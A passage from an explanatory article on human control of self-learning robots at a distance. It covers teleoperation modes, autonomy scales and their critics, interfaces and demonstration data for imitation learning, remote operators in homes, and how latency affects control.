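# Human control of self-learning robots at a distance, from direct remote control to mission adaptation

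## What are the ways of controlling a self-learning robot from a distance?

A person controls a robot from a distance when the two are in different places and connected by a communication link. For example, the person may sit in a control room while the robot is on the seabed, inside a damaged reactor or on Mars. Engineers built many of these robots for places that would injure or kill a human worker, but people now also use them in homes and on city streets. In the simplest form of remote control, the operator, meaning the person who controls, corrects, instructs or supervises the robot, commands every movement. If the robot has learned part of its work from data, the operator can do much less, and may only name a task or change the goal of a mission every few hours.

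*Kompetent im Einsatz* (Beyerer et al., 2021) is a white paper on robots for space, the deep sea and disaster areas by a working group of Plattform Lernende Systeme, Germany's platform for artificial intelligence. According to the paper, a self-learning robot in such a place is always part of a human-machine system. Human involvement can be very direct, as in remote control, or "only selective" (in the words of the English summary, *Competent in use*), as when somebody adapts the mission. In either case, the human defines the mission, may intervene at any time and carries the responsibility. The group's rule for dividing the work is "as much autonomy as possible – only as much human intervention as necessary".

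Beyerer and colleagues qualify the word "always" by conceding that the superior authority could in principle be a more capable machine, or a hierarchy of machines that passes hard decisions upwards. They put a human at the top because in 2021 they saw neither a system competent enough for that role nor a legal and ethical framework for using one. Their claim is therefore partly a judgement about the technology of that year and partly a view about who should answer for what a robot does. They support it with expert argument, not with experiments of their own.

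### What the robot learns, and when

Beyerer and colleagues define learning systems as machines, robots and programs that carry out tasks using models learned from data, so that nobody has to program each step. These systems can also keep learning during use. Learning and autonomy are separate properties. An intelligent prosthesis learns, but its wearer deliberately steers it. Some surgical robots work autonomously without learning. Staff configure them with a patient's scans, and the robots then carry out a fixed program on their own.

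For control, the important thing a robot learns is its policy, the rule that turns what it senses into what it does next. The policy has the form a = π(o; θ), where o is the current observation (for example, a camera image with depth and joint angles), a is the next action, and θ is the set of numbers, often millions of them, that training adjusts. A programmer could write such a rule by hand, but in a learning robot an algorithm finds θ from examples or by trial and error.

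A self-learning robot can learn before a mission or during it. In offline learning, as Beyerer and colleagues use the term, the model changes only after all the data has passed through training, and what the robot has learned stays fixed while it works. In online learning, each new item of data changes the model immediately. A robot that recognises paths in camera images could improve with every image it takes during the mission.

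A robot that learns online may forget what it learned earlier. A typical online step is θ′ = θ − η∇ℓ(θ), where ℓ measures the error on the newest example and η sets the size of the step. The step reduces that error without taking older examples into account. Because the robot uses the same parameters θ in every situation, an adjustment that helps in one can make it perform worse in another. Suppose engineers train a robot in clear water to recognise cracks in steel, and it then learns online through a week of murky water. It may get better at murky images and worse at the clear ones it used to handle.

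Beyerer and colleagues write that developers often fall back on offline methods because of forgetting. They recommend that robots learn primarily from earlier missions and exercises and use what they learned in later ones. "Self-learning" therefore often describes a robot that improves between missions, and its policy may be fixed during any particular dive.

### From the joystick to the mission

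The terms for the different kinds of control come largely from space robotics. The International Space Exploration Coordination Group (ISECG), a forum of space agencies, set up a team to study robots that people operate under a time delay. The team first had to work out what its members meant by common words. Wedler, Metcalfe and colleagues (2018) published the definitions in *Telerobotic Operations with Time Delay, Results from the ISECG GAP Assesment Team*, and the German white paper adopted them. Beyerer and colleagues add that the modes differ in where the operator is (far away, virtually on the spot or really there) and in how coarse the commands are. The modes can conveniently be ordered by the coarseness of their commands.

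One example is an underwater robot that inspects the steel legs of an offshore wind turbine. It has thrusters, cameras and an arm with a brush. Its job is to find the welds, clean off whatever has grown on them and photograph them to check for cracks.

In haptic telepresence, the operator moves a hand controller and the robot's arm continuously copies the movements. The controller also pushes back, so the operator feels the resistance when the brush meets a barnacle. High-resolution video adds to the impression of being there. Telemanipulation (teledriving, if the robot is a vehicle) uses the same kind of continuous command without the sense of touch. The operator sees on a screen that the brush has reached the steel and has to judge the pressure by eye. The commands are about equally fine in both modes, but the feedback differs. In both, the operator makes every operational decision and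 commands every movement. This is direct control, which most engineers call teleoperation.

In scripted control, the operator works one level higher and sends a prepared sequence of commands, such as to travel forty centimetres along the weld, press with ten newtons, stop and take a picture. The robot's own controller handles motion and force while it executes the script. A script can also contain tests, such as an instruction to repeat the stroke if the brush still meets resistance, but someone has to foresee each situation that needs one. If a current pushes the robot off the weld and the script doesn't cover that case, the robot keeps brushing even though it is no longer touching the weld.

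In supervisory control, the operator sends a task, such as "inspect weld 14", and watches the results. The robot must break the task into steps (swim there, find the weld, clean it, photograph it) and carry them out with its own control system. Task-level control is a plainer name for this, and it also covers cases where the operator approves or rejects tasks that the robot proposes.

In what Wedler and colleagues call autonomous decision-making, the operator gives the coarsest command in the list: a goal or set of goals, such as inspecting every weld below twenty metres and returning with a fifth of the battery left. The robot chooses the order of inspection and must find its own way round the fishing net wrapped around the second leg. Because a person supplies the goals, they still count this as a telerobotic mode, and call it the "ultimate" one.

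In mission adaptation, the operator sets goals, priorities and limits, and changes them at selected moments, for example to put the damaged leg first after a storm. *MOSAIC* (2026), which presents a control system for teams of different robots, places this kind of control at a separate mission level. At this level, the robots choose and claim objectives themselves and exchange plans to avoid conflicts, while the operator supervises progress and sets priorities. Any intervention here affects the whole team. The system also has a task level below this, for the behaviour of a single robot, and a driver level, where commands go directly to the motors or to low-level functions such as a walking policy. Operators can also give new goals in ordinary language. In the system for dismantling electric-car batteries in *Intent-Driven LLM Ensemble Planning for Flexible Multi-Robot Disassembly* (2025),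 operators may change the objectives while the robots are working, and a language model and a separate consistency filter check the revised plan.

Shared control has no single place in this order. Wedler and colleagues define it loosely, as a combination of teleoperated and autonomous control. A narrower definition is more useful, in which the operator and the policy both contribute to the movement at the same moment. The operator of the inspection robot guides the brush along the weld with a joystick, while the policy maintains the distance to the steel and compensates for the current. The operator's commands are as fine as in telemanipulation, but they determine only part of the motion.

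Authors also use the term in other ways. *A Mini-Review on Mobile Manipulators with Variable Autonomy* (2024) counts supervisory control as a form of shared control. *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* describes household robots that users command with eye movements and brain signals. It calls a middle level "shared autonomy", where the user picks a landmark and the robot travels there alone. That level would be close to supervisory control in the ISECG list.

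An operator can use several of these modes on one mission. In an example from Wedler and colleagues, a rover finds its own way to a destination and then follows a script to deploy a tool.

### The mode that the list leaves out

The ISECG definitions refer to an "automated control system" and to functions that decompose tasks, without distinguishing functions that engineers wrote from those an algorithm learned. For most purposes this is not a problem, because a learned policy can do the robot's share of the work in any mode that gives it one. The distinction matters when something goes wrong. Wedler and colleagues have the robot stop and wait for a human when it cannot find an acceptable course of action. The human's help solves the immediate problem and usually leaves a programmed robot's program unchanged, but for a learning robot it is also an example of what the policy should have done.

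Learning robots need a separate control mode called corrective intervention, in which the operator briefly takes over from a running policy and the correction may become training data. The operator and the policy take turns steering, whereas in shared control both steer at once. For example, if the brush slips off the weld, the operator takes the hand controller, guides the brush back for six seconds and lets go. The robot records its sensor readings and the operator's responses during those seconds, and a policy can learn from this data.

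Beyerer and colleagues see a special opportunity in such takeovers, because the human demonstrates in detail how to solve the current task. They advise operators to log all mission data and explicitly choose afterwards what to use for training. Not every takeover succeeds, and a robot that learned from all of them would also learn the operator's mistakes.

Corrective intervention also doesn't fit neatly into a ranking of commands from fine to coarse. It uses the finest command, a direct movement, but only for six seconds in an hour. A description of how a person controls a robot therefore has to include how coarse the commands are, how often the person sends them, and for how long.

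### Scales of autonomy and their critics

The best-known attempt to put all this on a single scale is Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978). Later authors condensed its long table into ten lines, which Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues reproduce in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (2011). At level 1 the computer offers no help. At levels 2 to 4 it offers all the options, then a few, then one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the human vetoes it within a set time. From level 7 it acts without asking. It always reports afterwards at level 7, reports only on request at level 8, and reports only if it decides to at level 9. At level 10 it ignores the human.

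Jenay Beer, Arthur Fisk and Wendy Rogers proposed another ten-level scale in 2014, for robots that interact with people. As Beyerer and colleagues summarise it, the scale divides autonomy into sensing, planning and acting, and the level depends on who does each. At the lowest level, a human does all three. Remote control and assisted remote control come next, followed by forms of shared control in which either the human or the robot takes the initiative. At the highest level, the robot senses, plans and acts alone. Carmakers have a shorter scale for automated driving, from zero to five.

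Johnson and colleagues made the most thorough case against such ladders, arguing that the levels mix different functions. Finding options, selecting one, approving it, starting the action and reporting on it are separate jobs, and some are work on the task while others are communication between partners. The levels also do not reliably run from less to more. Finding options can in effect mean making much of the choice, even though it seems a smaller job than choosing among them. This happens if the inspection robot decides which welds appear on the operator's list and the operator has no other way of knowing about the rest.

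They also distinguish two meanings of autonomy that a single number combines: self-sufficiency, or working without help, and self-directedness, or freedom from outside control. Their example is a slightly altered level 6, at which the machine can do every part of the task but acts only at a human's request and with a human's approval. Its level makes it semi-autonomous, although it is fully self-sufficient and not at all self-directed.

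How autonomous a robot is depends just as much on the size of its task. Some of the driverless cars in the Urban Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, could follow a road but could not cope with traffic. Those cars were fully autonomous if the task was defined as following an empty road. Johnson and colleagues point out that Sheridan and Verplank titled their original table as levels for "a single elemental decisive step". A level was never meant to describe a whole mission, and it doesn't show how long the machine can continue before it needs a person again. Sheridan later remarked that the descriptions had been "taken more seriously than were expected".

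One fix is to grade each function separately. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) provides a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far. It covers four kinds of function: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting. The inspection robot might then score high on acquiring images and low on deciding which cracks matter. Similar proposals continue to appear, including one in *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a review of hospital robots, for separate statements on what the robot can do, what the software can recommend, how far the work proceeds without input, and who sets goals and approves risky actions.

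*A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction* (Kim, Anthis and Sebo, 2024) separates human involvement while the robot runs from involvement beforehand. This distinction suits learning robots well because the people who choose the training data shape the policy, even if nobody operates the robot during the mission. The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, recommended abandoning the effort to define levels of autonomy.

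### Autonomy that varies during the mission

The German white paper also uses degrees of autonomy, but it does not assign each robot a fixed one. Beyerer and colleagues observe that designers of factory machines and cars usually settle on a single degree, or on two or three that the user can switch between, before the machine goes into service. That works where traffic rules or factory walls keep conditions regular. A disaster area or a seabed is irregular and mostly unknown, so the division of control between human and robot has to change while the robot is working, which is called variable autonomy. For example, a scouting robot on a rescue mission can cross open, level ground alone, but it is less competent among collapsed buildings, so the human does more there. A robot may also explore well on its own but get stuck, and then someone has to drive it free by remote control.

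*A Mini-Review on Mobile Manipulators with Variable Autonomy* sorts systems by whether only the human, only the machine, or both can change the degree of autonomy. A machine that makes this change needs to keep estimating whether it is able and allowed to do the current task alone, which Beyerer and colleagues call competence analysis. *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) recommends that planners specify the conditions for a change in advance. It gives the example of an unreliable drone near civilians, where the plan should require a shift to lower autonomy.

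Adjustable autonomy answers the critics' complaint about time, since a robot no longer carries one label for a whole mission, but it is a weaker answer to their complaint about functions. Johnson and colleagues had already included it among the approaches that rely on levels, and a level that changes every ten minutes can conceal as much as a fixed one. They want designers to ask what the operator and the robot need from each other at every step. For example, before the operator approves the cleaning of a weld, the robot should report what it proposes to do, why, and how confident it is.

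Beyerer and colleagues also want autonomy to be continuous, with the familiar levels as points along a line. This is the weaker part of their proposal. Shared control can smoothly vary the relative weight of operator and policy, but there is no halfway point between a joystick movement and the name of a task. *MOSAIC*, built five years later, uses three distinct levels.

### Three measures for comparing the modes

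Latency is the delay between an event at the robot and the arrival of the operator's response. It is usually measured as a round trip, because data must reach the operator before a command can be sent back. Sound travels about 1,500 metres a second in water, so an inspection robot with an acoustic link to an operator 1,500 metres away has a latency of at least two seconds, plus time for processing and thinking. In those two seconds the current may have moved the brush. Wedler and colleagues warn that operators without live data may base decisions on obsolete information, and that these decisions can be inappropriate or even hazardous. A link with low latency may still carry too little data for video, and Wedler and colleagues treat bandwidth, the amount of data a link can carry, as a separate limit.

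Workload is the mental and physical demand on the operator. Researchers measure it with questionnaires, with a second task that shows how much attention the operator has to spare, or with body signals such as heart rate. Both the intensity and the duration of the demand matter. *Workers expect basic social skills but limited autonomy from future robots* notes that a fully teleoperated robot needs its operator for the entire task, whereas a delivery robot can take orders at intervals and work unsupervised in between. The time a robot can work acceptably without attention is its neglect time. Giving fewer commands does not necessarily make the job easier. An operator who may have to take over at short notice needs situation awareness, an up-to-date understanding of what is happening around the robot and what will happen next, and maintaining it takes effort even when the operator is not giving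 commands.

Trust, as a measure, is how much a control arrangement requires the operator to rely on the robot without checking. In direct control the operator relies on the link and the motors, while mission adaptation adds reliance on the robot's choices, perhaps for hours. Beyerer and colleagues connect trust with workload, because people can turn their attention to other things only if they believe the system will do what they have asked. But operators can also trust a robot too much, so the aim should be calibrated trust, which is reliance that matches what the robot can actually do. This is harder with a robot that learns online, because its abilities may change after the operator has formed an opinion of them.

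## What happens when a person drives the robot directly?

In direct control, the operator moves the robot and uses its sensor readings to choose the next command. Raymond Goertz developed the first machine of this kind in the mid-1940s, according to *Robotic teleoperation in hazardous environments* (2026), a review of the field. People now also use direct control to produce training data, because a recording of a person driving a robot provides examples for training the robot's policy.

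### One command around the loop

Suppose an operator wants a robot arm to pick up a cup. Zhou, Hou and Baraka (2026), in *Static Is Not Enough*, describe a system in which the operator holds a virtual-reality (VR) controller, a handheld device whose position and orientation a headset tracks. In each control cycle, the software computes a movement for the gripper:

a_t = α(P_t − P_{t−1})

Here P_t is the hand's current position, P_{t−1} is its position one cycle earlier, and α is a scaling factor. If α is 0.5, moving the hand four centimetres moves the gripper two. For rotation, the software compares the hand's orientation with a stored reference. If the operator runs out of room, pressing the trigger resets the reference without moving the gripper, much like lifting a computer mouse and putting it back in the middle of the desk.

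The arm can only move by turning its joints, so a calculation called inverse kinematics finds joint angles that bring the gripper to its target. For the simulated humanoid in *BiGym 2.0* (2026), it converts each hand pose into targets for seven arm joints. The operator controls the rest of the body with two thumbsticks. The left one moves the robot across the floor, and the right one turns it and changes its height. The robot follows these commands with a slight lag, and its torso sways as it walks.

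The loop has to repeat quickly. *The Role of Embodiment in Intuitive Whole-Body Teleoperation for Mobile Manipulation* (Moyen, Krohn and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier experiment in which cutting the rate from 50 commands a second to 5 made tasks take 62% longer.

Finally, information returns to the operator. In telemanipulation this is only what the cameras see, and engineers call such a system unilateral. Haptic telepresence needs a bilateral system, which also returns force. Liang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Manipulation Exoskeleton*, built one around a motorised frame that the operator wears on the arms. The frame's elbow motor reproduces the torque, or turning force, that the robot measures at its own elbow. The shoulder needs two steps, because the robot's shoulder joints may have a different arrangement from those of the frame:

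F = (J_r⁻¹)ᵀ τ_r, then τ_e = J_eᵀ F

The robot measures the torques τ_r in its three shoulder joints. The first equation combines them into F, the overall turning force at the shoulder, and the second gives the torques τ_e that the frame's motors apply to reproduce it. The matrices J_r and J_e describe how turning each joint rotates the upper arm, J_r for the robot and J_e for the frame. With this feedback, a blindfolded operator could make the robot draw a sword from its sheath. Force feedback can make the control loop unstable if the link has a delay, which is one reason to leave it out.

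### Joysticks, headsets, leader arms and exoskeletons

A joystick usually sets a speed, so the robot keeps moving while the operator holds the stick to one side. For robot arms, the equivalent is a 3D mouse, a knob on the desk that the operator can push, lift, tilt and twist. With a VR controller, the gripper instead copies the movement of the operator's hand. Some headsets can track the hand without a controller. For the recordings in *Humanoid Everyday* (2025), the cameras of an Apple Vision Pro tracked the operator's wrists and fingers.

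Zhou, Hou and Baraka had 25 people drive a robot with both a VR controller and a 3D mouse. In two tasks that allowed slow, separate movements, the success rates did not differ significantly. In a task that required flipping an object in a pan, 31.2% of attempts with the VR controller succeeded and none with the 3D mouse, which smoothed the necessary flick into a steady motion. Participants also rated their workload from 1 to 7 on the NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire, and the average was 2.87 for the VR controller and 3.91 for the mouse. Everyone used the VR controller first, so tiredness may have worsened the mouse's results, although people had also practised the tasks by then.

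*A User Study on the Suitability of Teleoperation Interfaces* (Aoki and Itadera, 2026) compared a VR controller with a mouse in two tasks. The 23 participants used both devices, in balanced order, and pushed more buttons with the VR controller but turned more knobs with the mouse. A small, steady twist of the mouse keeps the gripper turning, whereas with the VR controller the user's wrist soon reaches its limit. The VR controller was also more physically demanding in both tasks. The better device therefore depends on the movement, and neither is clearly better for a job that mixes reaching with turning.

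A leader arm is a second robot arm that the operator moves by hand while the working arm copies its joint angles. Human and robot arms bend differently, and *UniBiDex* (2026) warns that under VR control, a natural hand movement can therefore demand an impossible joint angle or make the robot collide with itself. A leader arm with the same joints as the robot avoids this weakness by physically stopping the operator at the robot's limits. In *KUKAloha* (2026), operators of a construction robot succeeded in 60% of attempts with a leader arm and 35% with VR or augmented reality. The leader arm took 77.59 seconds, compared with 258.74 for a teach pendant, the handheld control box that factories use to program robots.

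Leader arms are bulkier than VR headsets, and a new robot may need a new leader arm. They can also cost much more. *U-ARM* (2025) lists a VR headset at $500 and ALOHA, a well-known two-armed leader system, at $24,000.

An exoskeleton such as the one Liang and colleagues built is like a leader arm that the operator wears. It captures the position of the operator's whole arm, including the elbow, which matters when the robot has to reach into a narrow gap. A tilt sensor costing about $9 lets the wearer steer the robot's wheeled base by leaning. The exoskeleton can drive several makes of robot arm, but its parts have a fixed length, so it doesn't fit every wearer equally well.

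### Why the work is slow and tiring

Even a skilled person works more slowly through a robot than by hand. *A Controlled Comparison of Manual and Teleoperated Intraocular Instrument Motion* (2026) compares people doing the same task with an eye-surgery instrument by hand and by teleoperation. On the fourth trial, the median time was 37.2 seconds by hand and 111.0 seconds by teleoperation. The teleoperated instrument took a shorter path, but it moved at about a quarter of the speed and made 58 movements, compared with 16.5 by hand. With practice, the time gap shrank by about 27 seconds per trial, but the difference in instrument speed did not detectably change.

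Part of the problem is the camera view. Moyen and colleagues had 20 people drive a wheeled robot around a kitchen to open a drawer, fetch a bottle, put it inside, close the drawer and park. Wearing a VR headset added 142 seconds, which they attribute to limited depth perception. It also increased the workload from a level they class as somewhat high to high. Everyone used hand controllers and only the display varied, so this doesn't contradict the good results for VR controllers. However, the comparison was biased towards the screens, because participants without a headset sat in the same room as the robot and could look at it directly, which a truly remote operator cannot do.

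The posture is also tiring. Participants often held their upper arm raised between 45 and 90 degrees, and a standard posture assessment indicated a medium risk of muscle and joint disorders in long sessions. Sickness from the headset was close to a level of concern. Moyen and colleagues expect sharper video with less delay to reduce it.

Liang and colleagues tested how force feedback affects operators' speed in a task that involved pressing a box against a wall and flipping it upright. With force feedback, operators completed 3.3 times as many demonstrations per minute as without it, reaching 71% of the speed of people using their own hands. The task favours force feedback because all of it depends on pressure. Force feedback is also safer, because an operator who can't feel resistance may push much too hard, and the arm can then lunge when the obstacle gives way.

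Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DexDirect*, isolated another difficulty, steering through a stand-in for the robot's arm. Ten beginners moved the same robot in three ways: by pulling a handle on its arm, by moving a tracked smartphone, and by moving their own arm in front of a camera. In one task, removing a block from a Jenga tower, they succeeded in 94% of attempts with the handle, 69% with the phone and 44% with the camera. Successful attempts took 10.5, 49.8 and 35.5 seconds, respectively. The handle demanded more physical effort but less mental effort. With the phone or camera, the operator has to cope with tracking errors and delay and keep translating between two workspaces. An operator kilometres away cannot use the handle, so for remote work these results show what the operator loses without it.

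### What the robot learns from a session

While the operator works, the computer records what the robot senses and what the operator tells it to do. Each episode in *LocoManiLab* (2026), for example, contains the operator's commands, the robot's measured state and images from its own point of view. Sensors run at different rates, so Kim and colleagues match each camera image with the joint and touch sensor readings closest in time. At their rate of 30 images a second, one hour of recording gives 108,000 pairs of an observation o_i and an action a_i.

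Imitation learning fits a policy to such examples. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, training looks for the parameters θ that bring the policy's actions as close as possible to the operator's:

minimise over θ: (1/N) Σ ‖π(o_i; θ) − a_i‖²

The sum runs over all N pairs. Suppose in one image the gripper is three centimetres left of the cup, and the operator moved it one centimetre to the right. If the policy proposes 0.4 centimetres, it is off by 0.6, and this pair adds 0.36 to the sum. Training changes θ to reduce the total. The formula contains no term for the cup or for success, so the policy learns to do what the operator did, including any mistakes. Even a policy that closely copies the operator can drift off course when it acts alone, because small errors lead to situations that no operator demonstrated.

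Squared error works poorly when operators solve the same problem in different ways. If half of them steer the robot left around a vase and half steer it right, the action with the smallest average error drives it straight into the vase. Many systems therefore train the policy to assign high probability to the demonstrated actions by minimising −(1/N) Σ log π(a_i | o_i; θ), where π(a | o; θ) is now the probability of action a after observation o. If the distribution is flexible enough, the policy can choose one side or the other. The diffusion policy that Kim and colleagues used also represents several possible movements. It starts from random numbers and refines them step by step into a short sequence of actions. After training on demonstrations made with the handle, it picked up and placed a cube in 90% of trials.

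### What makes a demonstration good

A useful demonstration normally succeeds, and the robot must be physically able to repeat it. The recording must also contain the information the operator acted on. In the box-flipping task, the operator could feel whether the gripper was pressing hard enough, but the camera images looked the same either way. Liang and colleagues trained one policy on 40 demonstrations with torque readings and another on the same demonstrations without them. The policy trained with torque readings succeeded in 17 of 20 trials, and the other succeeded in none. More demonstrations without torque readings would not have helped much, because they would also have lacked the information about force.

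The action in each pair can also be incomplete. When the robot had to reach between two computers to fetch a graphics card, a policy that had learned the position of the whole arm succeeded in 19 of 20 trials. A policy that had learned only the gripper's position, and had no torque data, kept bending the arm into the computers and never succeeded.

The easiest interface for the operator may not produce the best data. Moyen and colleagues compared two ways of driving their kitchen robot. In one, the operator moved the arm with a hand controller and the base with a foot-operated rudder. In the other, the operator used a single hand controller for both, alternating between modes that coordinated the whole body. The first method was 169 seconds faster. But when the researchers trained two policies to open the drawer, each on 50 demonstrations from one method, the policy from the faster method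 failed all five trials and the other succeeded in four. They suspect that separate control hid the connection between the movements of base and arm. Five trials are far too few to settle the matter, as they acknowledge, but a company that judged its operators only by speed could miss such an effect.

Failed attempts are useful as training data, though not for plain copying. For *Failure-Aware Bimanual Teleoperation via Conservative Value Guided Assistance*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded experts and novices and kept the failures. They labelled every step of a successful attempt +1 and every step of a failed one −1, then used the labels to train a program that estimates whether a command is likely to lead to failure.

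### Collecting demonstrations as a job

Policies need many demonstrations, and some people now produce them for a living. *Silicon Valley’s humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (The Spokesman-Review, 2026, reprinted from a May story in the Los Angeles Times) describes Fernando Flores as a "robot puppeteer" who can spend eight hours a day pouring the same cup of coffee. The kitchen study's warning about posture came from sessions of about two hours, in which participants did six runs, so it applies even more to a full working day.

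Other operators collect data in people's homes. BitRobot's *HIW500* (2026) is a public dataset of more than 500 hours in which people remotely controlled a Unitree G1 humanoid in real homes in Southeast Asia. Its tasks include sweeping the floor, restocking a fridge and washing clothes. The robot's head and wrist cameras record 30 images a second, so 500 hours produce about 54 million images per camera. But neighbouring images are nearly identical, and the variety of rooms, objects and operators probably matters more than the number of images. The director of a humanoid training centre in Beijing told the Global Times that the centre has more than 150 robots and has delivered nearly 30,000 hours of data (Zhang, 2026, *Beijing-based humanoid robotics open-source dataset hits 20m global downloads*).

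Recording people using their own hands is faster than teleoperation. In *RoboPaint* (2026), trained operators took 2.57 to 5.33 times as long to collect the same number of successful demonstrations by teleoperation. In November 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA released 100,000 hours of first-person video with head and hand tracking. O'Shei (2026) argues in *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data* that collecting as much by teleoperation would take decades. One robot working 2,000 hours a year would need 50 years, but 150 robots could in principle do it in four months if every hour produced usable data. The cost of robots and operators is therefore a bigger obstacle than time. However, human video lacks the robot's joint torques and motor limits, which teleoperation can record directly.

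### A remote operator in the home

Some companies combine data collection with a product. The Norwegian company 1X sells a humanoid called NEO for $20,000, or $499 a month. It can open doors and fetch things, but it needs training for more complicated chores such as laundry. When Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal spent a day with the robot, a 1X employee wearing a VR headset controlled it as it loaded forks into a dishwasher, wiped a table and folded a sweater, according to *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), an article in the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра.

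1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, has said openly that operators will do a significant part of the work at first, and that the first buyers must agree to let an employee see them and their home through the robot's cameras. He says this is necessary because the company cannot improve the product without customers' data. According to Компьютерра, a customer using what 1X calls Expert Mode chooses a task and a time in an app. The operator connects at that time and does the chore, and the session becomes a training example.

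1X has told customers that operators connect only with permission and at the agreed time. Customers can have people blurred in the picture and declare rooms off limits, and a ring of light on the robot's head shows when a session is active. Restricting what the operator sees also limits what the robot learns, since it gets no demonstrations from a bedroom it may not enter. The buyer accepts the terms, but a child or a visitor may not have agreed to anything, and the ring of light may be their only notice.

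In a home, direct control requires the householder to trust the operator and the company more than the robot. How long householders will need that trust depends partly on whether a robot needs demonstrations from each new home. Figure, another maker of humanoids, tested its Helix 2.5 network on chores such as making beds and folding towels in 30 homes where it had not trained. According to El Imparcial's *Robots de Figure entraron a 30 casas desconocidas para tender camas* (2026), the company reported that its complete success rate rose from 9% to 56%. At that rate, a robot would still often need someone to finish the job.

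## How much delay can each way of controlling a robot bear?

An operator who steers a robot by camera sees every event late, and the robot receives the operator's response later still. People hardly notice a delay of a few hundredths of a second. A few tenths of a second make a car hard to keep in its lane, and with a delay of a few seconds, the operator of a robot arm has to stop after every movement. A signal takes many minutes to travel to Mars and back, which is too long for anyone to steer a robot usefully, but a robot there can still carry out a task or pursue a goal.

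### Where the delay comes from

The total delay is a sum of parts:

L = sensing + encoding + transmission + display + human reaction + transmission back + actuation

A camera captures an image, software compresses it, the link carries it and a screen shows it. The operator then takes time to react, the command travels back, and the motors take time to respond.

The link can be a small part of this total. In *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation*, Provost, Hawlader and colleagues (2026) fitted motion sensors to the steering wheels of a remote-controlled car and its control station, and put a small lamp in front of the car's camera. Over a 5G network, the car's wheel followed the operator's after 306 milliseconds on average, and a flash of the lamp took another 193 to appear on the operator's screen. Transmission accounted for only about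 25 of these 499 milliseconds. The steering mechanism and its controller took roughly 270 and the camera about 120, both estimated by subtracting the other parts of the delay. A 4G network was only 18 milliseconds slower than 5G, so a better steering motor would have helped this car far more than a better network. These measurements do not include the driver's reaction time.

A vehicle moving at speed v with a delay L covers a distance d = vL before a response takes effect. A car travelling at 10 metres a second (36 km/h) covers 2.5 metres with a delay of 0.25 seconds, and 5 metres with the half-second delay that Provost and colleagues measured.

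Links differ in jitter, the variation in delay from one packet of data to the next, as well as in latency. *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) cites earlier work suggesting that remote control tolerates small, steady delays better than highly variable ones. A receiver can smooth out jitter by holding early packets until the late ones arrive, but this increases the average delay.

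Low bandwidth can make information old even before it leaves the robot. *Teleoperation With Time Delay* (Penin and Matsumoto, 2002), a survey of space robotics, describes the robot on the ETS-7 satellite, whose link carried 1.5 megabits a second. That was enough for two camera views, one refreshed three times a second and the other once a second. Just before each refresh, the slower picture was already a second out of date. Lost packets leave gaps in the picture or the commands, and if the whole link fails, the delay has no upper limit. The robot then needs a rule for what to do on its own, such as stopping.

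### Why operators stop and wait

*Remote manipulation with transmission delay* (Ferrell, 1965) reports that most people operating a remote manipulator with a delay spontaneously adopted a "move-and-wait" strategy. They made a movement without feedback, waited to see the result, and then made the next one.

This habit makes the duration of a job easy to estimate. If the job takes N movements of m seconds each, and the operator waits for one delay L after every movement, the total time is

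T = N(m + L)

Ten movements of 3 seconds each take 30 seconds without delay, 35 seconds with a delay of 0.5 seconds, and 60 seconds with a delay of 3 seconds. With a delay of 20 minutes, they take about 3 hours and 20 minutes, nearly all of it waiting.

The number of waits, N, also depends on the precision of the job. Ferrell found that N rose linearly with the logarithm of the ratio of distance moved to permitted error, so each halving of the permitted error adds about the same number of waits.

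Ferrell's manipulator could only move in two directions and grasp. Black (1970), in *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, repeated the test with an arm that could move and turn in every direction. Black delayed the camera picture by 3.5 seconds by recording it on one video recorder and running the tape to a second one, which played it back. Three people stacked blocks, moved a peg between holes and placed a plate over a peg. They took about ten times as long as without the delay, and the total time again rose with the number of waits. Each wait added slightly more than 3.5 seconds, so the formula slightly underestimates the total time.

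Delay impaired the final positioning most. Without delay, people compensated for the flat television picture by moving the gripper quickly back and forth until it looked right, which a 3.5-second delay made impossible. In the plate task, a smaller hole clearly lengthened positioning when there was a delay, but not reliably when there was none. A job that seems easy in a laboratory next to the robot may therefore be harder over a slow link.

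The delay at which people start to wait between movements differs between experiments. In *A Rate-Controlled Teleoperator Task With Simulated Transport Delays* (Pennington, 1983), four people lined up a simulated probe with a series of holes. They switched to moving and waiting at a delay of 0.25 seconds. The time they took then grew in proportion to the delay, but their accuracy did not change. *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency* puts the threshold at 1.5 to 2 seconds for a path-following task related to remote surgery.

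The instructions may explain part of the difference, since Pennington had told people that accuracy mattered more than speed. In the surgical study, people who could pause stayed accurate at delays beyond 1.5 seconds by taking longer, but accuracy tended to fall sharply when the experiment set the pace. Moving and waiting therefore works only if the scene stays the same while the operator waits, as it does with a block on a table but not in traffic.

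### Why delay makes a control loop unstable

An operator who keeps correcting while earlier corrections are still on their way can make an error grow. Suppose the underwater inspection robot's brush has drifted away from the weld, and the operator moves it back at a speed proportional to the error on the screen. A simple model is

x′(t) = −k·x(t − L)

Here x is the distance from the weld, x′ is the rate at which that distance changes, and k, the gain, is how strongly the operator corrects. With k = 1 per second, an operator who sees an error of 4 centimetres on the screen corrects it at 4 centimetres a second. But the screen shows the error as it was L seconds ago. When the brush reaches the weld, the screen still shows the brush off to one side, so the operator keeps pushing and overshoots.

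These overshoots die out if k and L are small enough. To find the limit, suppose that the brush swings from side to side forever, with x = cos ωt. Putting this into the equation gives

ω sin ωt = k(cos ωL cos ωt + sin ωL sin ωt)

Both sides can be equal at all times only if cos ωL = 0 and ω = k sin ωL. The smallest solution is ωL = π/2 with ω = k, so the swings stay the same size when kL = π/2, or about 1.57. They shrink when kL is smaller and grow when it is larger.

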